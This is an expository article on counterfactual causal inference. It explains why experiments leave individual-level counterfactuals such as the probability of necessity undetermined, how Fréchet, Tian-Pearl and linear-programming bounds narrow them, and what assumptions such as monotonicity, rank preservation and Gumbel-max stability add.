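The same problem arises when the outcome is a measurement. De Lara imagines a trial that gives each patient a random dose t between 0 and 10 and then records a health score. At each dose, the scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with variance 1 and mean

m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14),

so average health improves up to a dose of 7 and then declines. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5. The average at that dose is 7.82, so she was 2.82 below average, and only about one patient in 400 does so badly. What would she have scored with a dose of 6, where the average is 9.75?

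The obvious model is Y = m(T) + U, where T is the dose and U is a noise term with mean 0 and variance 1. Alice's U is −2.82, and keeping it fixed gives her a score of 9.75 − 2.82 = 6.93 at a dose of 6.

Suppose instead that Y = m(T) + U for doses below 5 and Y = m(T) − U for doses above 5. Perhaps whatever makes a patient respond badly to low doses also makes them respond well to high ones. Alice's U is still −2.82, but her score at a dose of 6 is now 9.75 + 2.82 = 12.57. A bell curve centred on zero is symmetrical, so U and −U have the same distribution, and the scores at every dose have the same distribution as under the obvious model.

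De Lara's remaining model gives each patient a random curve with a score for every possible dose. The curves are smooth, so a patient's luck at one dose resembles their luck at nearby doses, and the resemblance weakens as the doses get further apart. The correlation between doses of 4 and 6 is about 0.61. If Alice did badly at 4, then she would probably have done somewhat badly at 6, but we can't tell exactly what she would have scored.

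| How a patient's luck depends on the dose | Alice's score at a dose of 6 | Patients who would do worse on 6 than on 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 6.93 | none |
| It reverses above 5 | 12.57 | about 17% |
| It drifts | about 8.0, give or take 0.8 | about 1.5% |

In all three models, raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves the average score by 1.93. The models differ in their predictions for Alice and in how many people the higher dose would hurt.

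They disagree about the coupling, which is a joint distribution of outcomes under different treatments that matches the known distribution under each one. The trial gives us one pile of scores from patients on a dose of 4 and another from patients on a dose of 6. A coupling pairs each score in one pile with a score in the other, as if both belonged to the same patient. If a patient's luck stays the same, the best score goes with the best and the worst with the worst. If it reverses, the best goes with the worst. If it drifts, high scores tend to go with high scores, but not in strict order. The piles are the same in all three cases, and they are all we can observe from the trial.

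Anna's case works the same way. Her two piles contain only recoveries and failures to recover, so the share of pairs in which both outcomes are recoveries determines the whole coupling.

The coupling is easy to overlook. De Lara points out that adding a noise term to an equation, as in the obvious model, already fixes every counterfactual, because each patient then keeps the same rank at every dose. Most people who write such an equation are probably thinking about averages and don't mean to make a claim about ranks. The student's exam score had an equation of this kind, which is why her counterfactual came out as exactly 1.90. Varying the coefficients doesn't expose the assumption. Multiplying m(t) by a constant, for example, changes the predicted trial results but still pairs the best outcomes at one dose with the best at another. So someone who tests a model this way could conclude that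 Alice's answer is fairly secure without considering a different pairing.

When the only arrow runs from dose to score, every coupling of Alice's scores corresponds to some structural causal model, so the equations don't limit the choice of coupling. With more variables there are some limits. De Lara shows that if the background variables are independent of each other, the coupling has to respect the causal graph, which excludes some joint distributions that would otherwise fit.

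### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

These examples are simple and some are contrived, but the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, shows that the problem is common. The theorem concerns Pearl's three kinds of question: seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining "collapses" to doing for a particular model if every other model that gives the same answers to all questions about doing also gives the same answers to all questions about imagining. Enough experiments would then determine every counterfactual. The collapse of doing to seeing is defined in the same way. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, neither collapse occurs. Their theorem covers acyclic models with finitely many modelled variables, each with finitely many values.

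The part about imagining rests on a small change to Anna's trial. We can take one patient who recovers with or without the drug and one who recovers in neither case, and swap their outcomes without the drug. The drug now helps the first and harms the second. The same numbers of patients recover with and without the drug as before, but a has changed slightly, and so has Anna's probability of necessity. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a similar swap is possible in nearly any model where the variables affect each other at all.

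"Almost every" means that the probability of randomly drawing a model that collapses is zero, provided that the draw spreads its probability smoothly over the possible models. In trials like Anna's, each possible result is a point in a square, with the recovery rate with the drug along one side and the rate without it along the other. The swap, or its reverse, is possible unless one of the rates is exactly 0% or exactly 100%. The exceptions are therefore the four edges of the square, which have no area.

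Some of the exceptions are familiar. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a fair coin sets X to 0 or 1, and Y copies X. Experiments would show that Y always takes the value X is set to. Only one response type fits that result, so every counterfactual is settled. A working light switch behaves this way, and engineers build such devices on purpose. Natural and engineered systems aren't drawn at random from a smooth distribution of models, so the fact that exceptions have probability zero is weak evidence that we will never meet one.

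In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a version of the theorem that doesn't depend on drawing models at random. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests will almost certainly accept it eventually if it is true, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting it below some fixed limit at every stage. They prove that we can't verify that we are dealing with an exception, where experiments determine all the counterfactuals, even if we can run every conceivable experiment as often as we like. We also can't verify any assumption that would let us infer counterfactuals in general from experiments.

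Suppose none of 1,000 untreated patients recover. If the true recovery rate without treatment is exactly zero, no patient who recovers on the drug would have recovered without it. But a true rate of one in 10,000 would also usually produce no recoveries among 1,000 patients, and for any larger trial there is a smaller rate that would do the same. We could refute the hypothesis that the rate is exactly zero by finding one untreated patient who recovers, but we could never confirm it.

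Ibeling and Icard prove that their result holds even when we know the temporal order of the variables. They also prove that experiments generally don't determine the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl had already pointed out that the causal graph and the data don't determine it, even when nothing confounds cause and effect. In Anna's trial we know the whole graph, which is a single arrow, and all three models in the table share it.

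### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem shows that some counterfactuals are undetermined in almost every model, but not how wide the range of possible answers is. If 60% of patients recovered with a drug and only 1% without it, then a could be at most 0.01, and the probability of necessity would be at least 98%. This model doesn't collapse, since the answer could be anywhere from 98% to 100%, but few people would care about the difference.

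Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against reading the theorem as proof that all counterfactuals are undetermined. In their invented population, doctors gave a drug mainly to resistant patients. Of the people who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of the rest, and 40% of the whole population would have survived if nobody had taken it. Together with the share of people who took the drug, these figures determine how many of them would have survived without it.

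We can answer the counterfactual question of how many people who took the drug would have survived without it by subtraction. The people who didn't take the drug make up 71% of the population, and 32% of them survived, or about 23% of the population. If nobody had taken the drug, 40% of the population would have survived, so the remaining 17% must come from the people who did take it. They make up 29% of the population, so about 60% of them would have survived without the drug. In fact, 74% of them survived. The drug therefore improved survival by about 14 percentage points in the group that took it, even though giving it to everyone would have caused more deaths overall.

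We didn't need the equations for this because the question concerns only one unseen outcome for each person, the outcome without the drug. Questions that require pairing two outcomes are harder, and Wu and Wang use this difference to classify causal questions.

Extra assumptions can also settle some questions about pairings. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) divides these assumptions into those about the causal graph and those about the form of the equations, and notes that the known results are few and limited in scope. Without such assumptions, we can say that the drug raised survival from 60% to 74% among the people who took it, but not how many of the survivors would have died without it.

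## How far data can narrow the answer

Anna's trial puts her probability of necessity between one third and 1. That range is wide, but it rules out, for example, a 20% chance that she needed the drug. Statisticians call the ends of such a range bounds. They can calculate the bounds without knowing the equations, and other kinds of data can sometimes narrow the range.

### Limits on an overlap

Anna's range comes from a rule about overlapping groups, which Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, credit to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Suppose a share p of patients would recover with the drug and a share q would recover without it. The share a who would recover either way can't be larger than p or larger than q. It can't be too small either. A share 1 − p would stay ill with the drug, and a share 1 − q would stay ill without it. Even if these two groups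 have no members in common, they account for only (1 − p) + (1 − q) of the patients, and everyone else recovers either way. The Fréchet bounds are therefore

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ a ≤ min(p, q).

Shu and Li use a picture to show that the lower limit is attainable. They arrange all the patients around a circle and lay the two groups who stay ill end to end along it. If the groups fit without overlapping, the fraction of patients left over is exactly p + q − 1, and these patients recover in both cases. If the groups don't fit, they cover the whole circle, so no patient recovers in both cases.

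For Anna, p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, so a again ranges from 0 to 0.4, and the probability of necessity is between one third and 1.

The probability of necessity is the chance that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without the treatment. Its upper limit falls below 1 only when the recovery rates with and without treatment add up to more than 100%. Suppose 90% of patients recover with a drug and 70% without it. Then between 60% and 70% would recover with or without the drug. The probability of necessity is therefore between 22% and 33%, so most treated patients who recovered would have done so anyway, whatever the mechanism.

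The lower limit depends only on the relative risk, which is the rate with the treatment divided by the rate without it. Tian and Pearl show that the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/(relative risk) when there is no confounding. Anna's relative risk is 1.5, so her lower limit is one third. Ann's aspirin trial, with recovery rates of 30% and 12%, has a relative risk of 2.5, so there is at least a 60% chance that the aspirin cured her headache.

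Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not". A plaintiff whose exposure has a relative risk of 1.5 may have a probability of necessity of 90%, but the experimental data can't show it.

### What free choice adds

Tian and Pearl invented a lawsuit in which Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died. In the manufacturer's trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it. On their own, these figures narrow the probability that Mr. A would have lived without the drug only to between 12.5% and 100%.

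His family's lawyers also have records of patients who decided for themselves whether to take the drug, and half of them did. Of every 1,000 who took it, 2 died, and of every 1,000 who avoided it, 28 died. This makes the drug look protective, but the manufacturer wants the court to ignore the records because the patients who took the drug may have differed from those who avoided it.

That difference makes the records useful. Suppose there are 2,000 patients, 1,000 of whom would choose the drug. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would die if nobody took it. The records show 28 deaths among the 1,000 who avoided the drug, so none of the 1,000 choosers would have died without it. Two of the choosers did die, so the drug must have killed both, and Mr. A's probability of necessity is 1.

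| Deaths | 1,000 who choose the drug | 1,000 who avoid it | All 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody takes the drug | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| If everybody takes the drug | 2 | 30 | 32 |

The last column comes from the trial. The 2 and the 28 come from the records, and subtraction gives the 0 and the 30.

Tian and Pearl's explanation is that terminally ill patients avoid this drug. A patient's choice is therefore evidence about the patient's health, and the trial removes this evidence by assigning the drug at random. Shu and Li point out that if people's choices were unrelated to their response types, the records would add nothing to the trial's results. The records are informative here because of confounding, which also makes them misleading about average effects.

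The same reasoning gives a general formula. The trial's untreated group shows how many people would have the outcome without the drug. Subtracting the avoiders who had it leaves the choosers who would have had it anyway. We also know how many choosers did have it. Applying the Fréchet bounds to the choosers alone gives Tian and Pearl's bounds on the probability of necessity:

- Lower bound: the larger of 0 and [P(Y=1) − P(Y₀=1)] / P(X=1, Y=1).
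- Upper bound: the smaller of 1 and [P(Y₀=0) − P(X=0, Y=0)] / P(X=1, Y=1).

The probabilities of Y₀ come from the trial, and the others come from the records. For Mr. A, the lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. As Dawid and colleagues note, the formula doesn't use data from the trial's treated group.

The same data narrow the answer much less for the avoiders. If they had all taken the drug, 30 would have died. Those 30 could include all 28 avoiders who died without it, or they could all be among the 972 who survived. The chance that a surviving avoider would have died on the drug is therefore between 0.2% (2 of 972) and 3.1% (30 of 972).

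The certainty about Mr. A also depends on the exact number of deaths in the trial. If the untreated group had 15 deaths per 1,000 instead of 14, then 30 of the 2,000 would die without the drug, including 2 choosers. Those might be the same 2 who died with it, so the lower bound would drop from 1 to 0. With 13 deaths, the trial and the records would be inconsistent, because only 26 people would die without the drug and the records already show 28. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, chance can easily move the count by three or four deaths. Tian and Pearl say that they contrived the numbers and that the conclusion ignores sampling error.

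Combining the sources also requires that they describe the same population and that a drug works the same way whether a patient chose it or a researcher assigned it. In *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, Deja (2026) recommends a design that meets the first condition. Researchers randomly assign some participants to a treatment and let the others choose. The second condition could still fail, for example if people do better because they are pleased to get the treatment they wanted.

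Records can narrow the answer even when they don't settle it. Deja cites an example about a scarce vaccine, where the question is what share of people would survive with it but die without it. Trial data alone put this share at 20% to 57% for older patients and 10% to 55% for younger ones. Adding records can narrow the ranges to 20% to 40% for older patients and 40% to 55% for younger ones, so a health authority would know to vaccinate younger patients first.

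### Turning data into constraints

Subtraction works well for one treatment and one outcome. For more complicated cases, Balke and Pearl's general method is to list the response types, write the data as equations about their shares, and find the smallest and largest answers consistent with those equations.

For Anna, these are the three equations that the shares of the four response types must satisfy. Under them, the share of helped patients is at least 0.2 and at most 0.6. Dividing both bounds by 0.6, the share who recover with the drug, again gives one third to 1. In Balke and Pearl's party example, the same method puts the chance that Bob would have gone between 89% and 100%.

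Minimising or maximising a weighted sum under equations like these is called linear programming, and standard software does it quickly. *Nonparametric bounds for vaccine effects in randomized trials* (2025) writes the problem in a compact general form. Let q be the list of shares, p the list of observed percentages, and R a table showing which types contribute to which percentage. We then minimise and maximise the quantity of interest over every q whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1, and which satisfies Rq = p.

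Balke and Pearl's fictional case about PeptAid, an antacid, shows how much this can reveal. The marketer mailed free samples to a random 10% of households. Researchers then recorded who took PeptAid and who developed an ulcer:

| | Received a sample | Received no sample |
|---|---|---|
| Took PeptAid, ulcer | 14% | 32% |
| Took PeptAid, no ulcer | 17% | 32% |
| Did not take it, ulcer | 67% | 4% |
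| Did not take it, no ulcer | 2% | 32% |

A person might respond to a mailed sample of PeptAid in four ways, and their stomach might respond to PeptAid itself in four ways, making 16 combined types. Linear programming over these types shows that PeptAid lowers the average risk of an ulcer by 15 to 23 percentage points. But Mr. Smith, who received a sample, took it and developed an ulcer, would have had at most a 7% chance of developing the ulcer without it.

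We can check the 7% by hand. Because the mailing was random, both columns describe the same mix of people. Without PeptAid, the 67% in the first column get an ulcer and the 32% at the bottom of the second column don't, which leaves 1% whose outcome is unknown. People like Mr. Smith make up 14%, and none of them are in the 67%, because they took the sample. Any of them who would have had an ulcer without PeptAid must be in the remaining 1%, so they are at most 1/14, or about 7%, of people like him. This assumes that receiving a sample affects ulcers only by getting people to take PeptAid.

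### Hidden causes and larger models

A hidden factor, such as stomach pain, might affect both whether someone takes PeptAid and whether they get an ulcer. Larger models may have several hidden factors, each affecting different variables, and we usually don't know how many values each factor can take.

Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, proved that if the observed variables have finitely many values, hidden factors with finitely many values are always enough to reproduce a model's counterfactual probabilities. Suppose Z affects X and X affects Y, all three are yes-or-no variables, one hidden factor affects Z and Y, and another affects X and Y. Z has two possible values, and there are four possible rules for how X depends on Z and four for how Y depends on X. For each hidden factor, 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 values are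 then enough to reproduce the counterfactual probabilities of any model with this graph.

The resulting optimisation is harder than linear programming because the hidden factors are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the constraints contain products. A search may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, which Balke and Pearl warned would produce false bounds. Zhang and colleagues note that an exact solution can take exponentially long, and the number of hidden values also grows very quickly. If Z, X and Y have ten possible values each, the formula gives 10 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²¹ values for each hidden factor.

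For such cases, Zhang and colleagues randomly sample models that fit the data, compute the counterfactual in each, and take the range of answers. In their test on a ten-valued version of the graph with 1,000 simulated records, the range was 49% to 85% and the true answer was 64%. A sampled range only approximates the full range and may miss the most extreme models.

Some newer methods avoid much of this work. Shu and Li study questions about several treatments at once, such as whether a patient would recover fully on a high dose, partly on a medium dose and not at all without treatment. With n doses and n outcomes, the original program has nⁿ × n unknowns. Shu and Li proved that we only need to track whether a person would have the specified outcome at each of the k doses in the question, which takes 2ᵏ × n unknowns. For a question about three of ten doses, this reduces 100 billion unknowns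 to 80. They also proved that a formula gives the exact bounds, so we don't need to solve the program.

Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, use only the variable order implied by the question instead of a causal graph. They merge response types when the differences between them don't affect the data or the question. They applied this to admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, with gender, department and admission as the variables, and asked how the admission rate would change if applicants were women instead of men but still applied to the departments they would have chosen as men. Merging reduced the linear program from 294,912 unknowns to 60.

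The answer could lie anywhere from a fall of 69 percentage points to a rise of 69. Assuming that no hidden factor affects both gender and admission narrowed this range to about 50 points in either direction. A standard model with a full causal graph gave a single figure, a rise of 4 points. Nearly all of that precision came from the assumptions in the graph, and faster computation didn't add to it.

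### Measuring something else

Data of a different kind can narrow the range without such strong assumptions. Suppose a blood test before Anna's trial divided 1,000 patients into two groups of 500, with these results:

| | Marker present | Marker absent | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover if all take the drug | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Recover if none do | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Helped, using the marker | 350 to 400 | 0 to 150 | 350 to 550 |
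| Helped, ignoring the marker | | | 200 to 600 |

The overall recovery rates are still 60% and 40%, but computing the Fréchet bounds in each group and adding them up gives a narrower range. Without knowing Anna's own test result, her probability of necessity is now between 58% and 92%. If she has the marker, it is between 78% and 89%. If she doesn't, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. Learning more about a person can therefore widen that person's range, and only the range for the whole population is guaranteed not to widen.

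*Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) proposed this procedure for trials and records together. Deja cites a breast cancer study of 192 patients in which the treatment made the difference for at most 23.7% of patients. Grouping lowered that upper bound to 16.8% and left the lower bound at zero. For the probability of necessity, grouping raises the lower bound only when the treatment increases the outcome in some groups and reduces it in others, as the drug does in the table.

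Accounting for another variable can narrow the range considerably. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) gives an invented example of 900 people and a drug meant to prevent diabetes. The question is what share of people would stay free of diabetes with regular use, develop prediabetes with occasional use, and develop diabetes with no use. Overall, each of these responses is common, at 55% or more, and the share of people with all three could be anywhere from 0 to 55.1%. Taking family history into account narrows the range to 0 to 3.3%, because in each family-history group one of the responses is rare. Among people with no known family history, for example, only 6 of the 180 non-users developed diabetes. The calculation assumes that family history explains all the confounding between taking the drug and getting diabetes.

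Using many characteristics at once leaves too few people in each group. Deja cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no characteristics and ten million records, half from experiments and half from observation. Of the 32,768 possible combinations, only 529 appeared more than 1,300 times in both halves. Deja's own method sorts people into a few groups by how their characteristics predict their choices and outcomes. In simulations with 1,500 people, it achieved 80% to 85% of the narrowing possible with the full set of characteristics.

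Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, address a different gap in the data, such as when one study reports results by age and another by smoking, but no table combines the two. Xie and Li include both tables as constraints in a single linear program, which can give a narrower range than either table alone.

A variable on the path from treatment to outcome can also help narrow the answer. Suppose Anna's drug works only by breaking the fever early. It does this in half of patients, and the fever never breaks early without it. Of the patients whose fever breaks early, 80% recover, compared with 40% of the others. The overall recovery rates are still 60% with the drug and 40% without it.

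The drug can help only the 500 of 1,000 patients whose fever it breaks, and 400 of those 500 recover with it. If nothing hidden affects both fever and recovery, 200 of the 500 would have recovered without the drug. The drug therefore helps at least 200 and at most 300 patients, and Anna's probability of necessity is between 33% and 50%. If we also know that her fever broke, the probability is between 50% and 75%. If her fever didn't break, the probability is zero, because the drug did nothing for her.

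Shu and colleagues give formulas for this kind of narrowing, which lowers the upper bound but does not change the lower one. Combining an intermediate variable with characteristics measured beforehand is harder, because Xie and Li's constraints then include products, which make the program nonlinear.

### What a range means

Every number in Anna's range is the correct answer in some model that fits the trial. Researchers call bounds sharp when this holds at both ends, because then nobody can tighten them without new assumptions or a different kind of data.

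Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't shrink as the sample grows, because even a much larger trial would leave *a* undetermined. Zhang and colleagues' sampled ranges also converge to the bounds as the data grow, so they narrow to a single value only if the bounds coincide.

With a limited sample, the ends of the range are uncertain. The lower bound is the largest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to be too high, and the upper bound is the smallest of several, so it tends to be too low. Inserting estimates directly into the formulas therefore tends to give too narrow a range. In Deja's simulations, intervals based on this approach included each true end in 78.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the setup. Choosing the relevant formula on one half of the data and evaluating it on the other raised this to between 93% and 100%, but made the intervals wider.

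The range also doesn't make any value inside it more likely than another. Taking the midpoint of Anna's range, two thirds, would be an extra assumption about which models are plausible. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) makes such assumptions explicit. It starts with a probability distribution over models and counts a question as answerable if a computer search finds an estimate that is usually close enough to the truth under that distribution. Two researchers who start with different distributions can then reach different answers for Anna, and a larger trial won't resolve the disagreement.

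## Assumptions that select one answer

The trial shows only that Anna's probability of necessity is between one third and 1. Getting a single number requires an assumption about how a patient's outcome with the drug relates to the same patient's outcome without it. Researchers have proposed several such assumptions for different kinds of outcome, and some are much easier than others to check against data.

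### Nobody is harmed

Monotonicity is the assumption that a treatment never moves anyone's outcome in the wrong direction. For Anna's drug, it means that everyone who would recover without the drug would also recover with it. The share of harmed patients, 0.4 − a, is then zero, so a is 0.4 and Anna's probability of necessity is one third. The severity model gives the same answer, which is also Tian and Pearl's lower bound, so a court that assumes monotonicity uses the number most favourable to the defendant.

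A trial can refute the claim that a drug never harms anyone by showing that fewer patients recover with it than without it. This can happen in a subgroup even if the drug helps on average. In the blood-test example, 300 of the 500 patients without the marker would recover untreated, but only 150 would recover on the drug, so the drug harms at least 150 people. Assuming monotonicity would still give Anna a probability of one third, although the data imply that it is at least 58%.

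Records of what patients chose can also refute monotonicity. Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Monotonicity*, imagine a man who sues a drug company, claiming that he would have recovered from depression without its antidepressant. In the company's trial, 58% recover with the drug and 47% without it, and its experts say the drug can't prolong depression. But in independent records, 60% of patients chose the drug and 30% of them recovered, compared with 50% of those who avoided it, so 38% recovered overall.

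According to the trial, 47% would have recovered if nobody had taken the drug. The only difference in the records is that some people took it, so the drug must have prevented recovery in at least 9% of patients. In general, if a drug never harms anyone, the recovery rate in the records must lie between the trial's two rates. The example is invented, and it is extreme because its figures imply that every patient who avoided the drug would have recovered if they had taken it.

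Confirming monotonicity is much harder. Given a trial's results, the share of patients harmed could be as large as the share who recover without the drug or the share who stay ill with it, whichever is smaller. For Anna's drug, this maximum is 40%. The maximum is zero only if nobody recovers without the drug or everybody recovers with it, and no finite trial can show that a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. Mueller and Pearl give the example of advertising a new product, which can't lose a sale because people who haven't heard of the product can't buy it. We know this from how buying works, and a trial would add little. Records can also bring the maximum harm down to zero, but only if several percentages match exactly.

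A weaker version of monotonicity says only that the drug affects everyone in the same direction, without saying which. Trial results from a large population can never count against it, because any mix of helped and harmed patients gives the same recovery rates with and without the drug as some mix that lacks one of those types. *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (Chen, Roth and Spiess, 2025) examines whether a trial can provide evidence against the assumption when it covers only the participants. Suppose there are two participants and one of them gets the drug. If one would recover with or without the drug and the other would not recover in either case, exactly one recovers. If the drug helps one and harms the other, either both recover or neither does. Repeating the random assignment on the same two people would reveal the difference, but researchers can only do it once.

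Chen and colleagues proved that we can learn very little from one assignment. If a test wrongly rejects the claim at most 5% of the time, its chance of detecting a violation, averaged over violations similar to the one it is designed for, is at most 12.6%, however large the trial. With 30 participants, half of them treated, the best such test has a 31% chance of detecting a drug that harms 18 and helps 12, but it never detects one that harms 17 and helps 13.

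Someone who doubts that a drug is harmless to everyone can instead assume a limit on the share of patients it harms. Mueller and Pearl show how such a limit narrows the bounds. If Anna's drug harms at most 5% of patients, it helps between 20% and 25%, and her probability of necessity is between 33% and 42%. The limit has to come from knowledge of how the drug works, since the data alone can't narrow the range any further.

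Monotonicity settles Anna's question partly because there are only two outcomes. Suppose instead that 40% of untreated patients have a bad result, 30% a fair one and 30% a good one, and that treatment changes these shares to 20%, 30% and 50%. Treatment might move 20% of all patients from bad to good and leave the fair ones as they were. Or it might move 20% from bad to fair and another 20% from fair to good. Both cases satisfy monotonicity because nobody is harmed, but an untreated patient who had a fair result would have had no chance of a good result with treatment in the first case and a two-thirds chance in the second. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) gives bounds for ordered outcomes like these, and monotonicity narrows them.

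### Keeping a patient's rank

Rank preservation is the stronger assumption that each patient would have the same position among all patients under every treatment. A patient who does better than 30% of people untreated would also do better than 30% if everyone were treated. If F_x(y) is the share of patients who would score y or less under treatment x, then a patient who scored y under x would have scored

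y′ = F_{x′}⁻¹(F_x(y))

under x′. For outcomes with only two values, this is the same as monotonicity. In the example with three results, it implies that the patient with the fair result would have had a two-thirds chance of a good one.

Additive noise is stricter than rank preservation because it preserves a patient's distance from the average as well as their rank. Alice scored 2.82 below average on a dose of 4, so she would score 9.75 − 2.82 = 6.93 on a dose of 6. A trial can refute additive noise, because the assumption implies that scores have the same spread and shape at every dose. If the standard deviation were 1 at a dose of 4 but 2 at a dose of 6, the additive model would be wrong. Rank preservation would then put Alice 2.82 standard deviations below average at a dose of 6, with a score of 9.75 − 5.64 = 4.11.

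Rank preservation can match any pair of distributions, so the two sets of scores could not refute it. It can still be badly wrong. Insulin, for example, can rescue someone with diabetes and make a healthy person collapse, so the people who would do worst without an injection may do best with one.

### One-to-one noise

Additive noise models belong to a larger family in which, with the direct causes fixed, each value of the noise term gives a different outcome. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, call these models bijective, or one-to-one. The family includes models in which the treatment also changes the spread of the noise, as in the example where Alice's score would be 4.11. If we know the equation, a patient's treatment and outcome determine the exact value of the noise, so abduction leaves no uncertainty and the counterfactual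 is a single number.

Many equations in this family have the same counterfactuals because they differ only in how they label the noise. We could write Alice's model as Y = m(T) + U, where U is her difference from the average, as Y = m(T) − W, where W is how far she falls short of the average, or as Y = m(T) + 2V, where V is half of U. Alice has U = −2.82, W = 2.82 and V = −1.41, and each equation gives her 6.93 on a dose of 6.

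Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that two one-to-one models have the same counterfactuals exactly when the same relabelling of this kind turns one into the other for every treatment. The model in which Alice's luck reverses above a dose of 5 fails this condition, because we would have to flip the sign of U at high doses but not at low ones.

It is therefore enough to recover the noise from the data up to a relabelling. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show that this is possible if the outcome always rises with the noise, or always falls with it, and the noise is independent of the treatment. For a measured outcome such as Alice's score, the condition on the outcome is rank preservation again. If hidden factors affect both treatment and outcome, recovering the noise requires additional data, such as a variable that influences the treatment but is unrelated to the noise. A random mailing of free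 samples is one example.

A test of the approach used video streaming, where software picks the picture quality for every few seconds of video. The question is how fast a segment would have downloaded at another quality. The hidden noise is the capacity of the connection. More capacity means a faster download at any quality, so there is a physical reason to expect the outcome to rise with the noise. A simulator supplied the true counterfactuals. The approach's average squared error was between 4% and 10% of that of a standard method, depending on the kind of data. The standard method assumes that the choice of quality doesn't affect download speed.

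The assumption does not suit yes-or-no outcomes. If recovery is a one-to-one function of the noise, the noise can have only two values. Since 60% recover with the drug and 40% without it, the 60% who recover with it must be exactly the people who would not recover without it. This is the model with two strains of the illness, and Anna's probability of necessity would be 1. If the rates had been 60% and 50%, no one-to-one model with noise independent of the treatment would fit.

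The assumption is also too weak when the outcome consists of two or more measurements. If each patient's noise is a point in a round cloud, rotating the cloud by 90 degrees moves every patient but leaves the cloud looking the same. A model that applies this rotation under only one treatment still fits the trial perfectly, but its counterfactuals are different. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) states the requirement that all models that fit the data recover the same noise, up to a relabelling that doesn't depend on the treatment.

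### Gumbel-max and counterfactual stability

Ranks need an order, and some outcomes have none, such as which of four conditions a patient develops. We can impose an order, but the answer may then depend on it. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe four outcomes with these probabilities:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
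| Under the actual treatment | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Under the alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A patient had outcome 2. If we order the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4, this patient's rank is between 25% and 50%, and patients at those ranks would have outcome 3 under the alternative. If we order them 1, 2, 4, 3, those patients would have outcome 4. No trial can determine which order is right. The switch to outcome 3 also seems odd, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

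Oberst and Sontag therefore proposed a condition called counterfactual stability. Suppose a patient had outcome i, whose probability is p_i under the actual treatment and p′_i under the alternative. The patient could have had a different outcome j only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i,

which means that the alternative multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. This rules out the switch from 2 to 3.

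With two outcomes, stability reduces to monotonicity. Anna's drug multiplies the probability of recovery by 1.5, from 40% to 60%, and the probability of staying ill by two thirds. Under stability, a patient who would recover without the drug would therefore also recover with it, so Anna's probability of necessity is again one third.

Oberst and Sontag also gave a mechanism that satisfies stability for any number of outcomes. For each outcome j, the mechanism draws a random number u_j uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes g_j = −log(−log u_j), called Gumbel noise. The patient's outcome is the one with the largest log p_j + g_j.

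This mechanism gives the right probabilities. Let E_j be −log u_j. Then log p_j + g_j equals −log(E_j / p_j), so the largest total belongs to the outcome with the smallest E_j / p_j. E_j is distributed like the waiting time for an alarm that is equally likely to ring at any moment, and dividing by p_j makes the alarm ring p_j times as often. The mechanism therefore selects the outcome whose alarm rings first. The chance that j's alarm rings first is proportional to p_j, and because the probabilities add up to 1, it equals p_j.

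In the counterfactual, we keep every E_j and change only the probabilities. If i's alarm rang first, j's alarm can overtake it only if the change speeds up j's alarm by a larger factor than i's, which is the stability condition.

*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) uses an example with three outcomes to show how much stability leaves undetermined. Without treatment, 20% of patients have a bad result, 30% a fair one and 50% a good one. With treatment, the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%. The counterfactual question is what would have happened to an untreated patient with a fair result if they had been treated.

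Treatment multiplies the probability of a bad result by 1, a fair one by two thirds and a good one by 1.2. Stability therefore allows the patient to switch to either bad or good. It doesn't allow anyone to switch to fair, so the 20% with fair results under treatment must all come from the 30% who had them anyway. The patient thus has a two-thirds chance of the same result. Stability doesn't determine how to divide the remaining third:

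| | Bad | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment makes nobody worse | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Gumbel-max | 6% | 67% | 27% |
| Stable model with the most harm | 33% | 67% | 0% |

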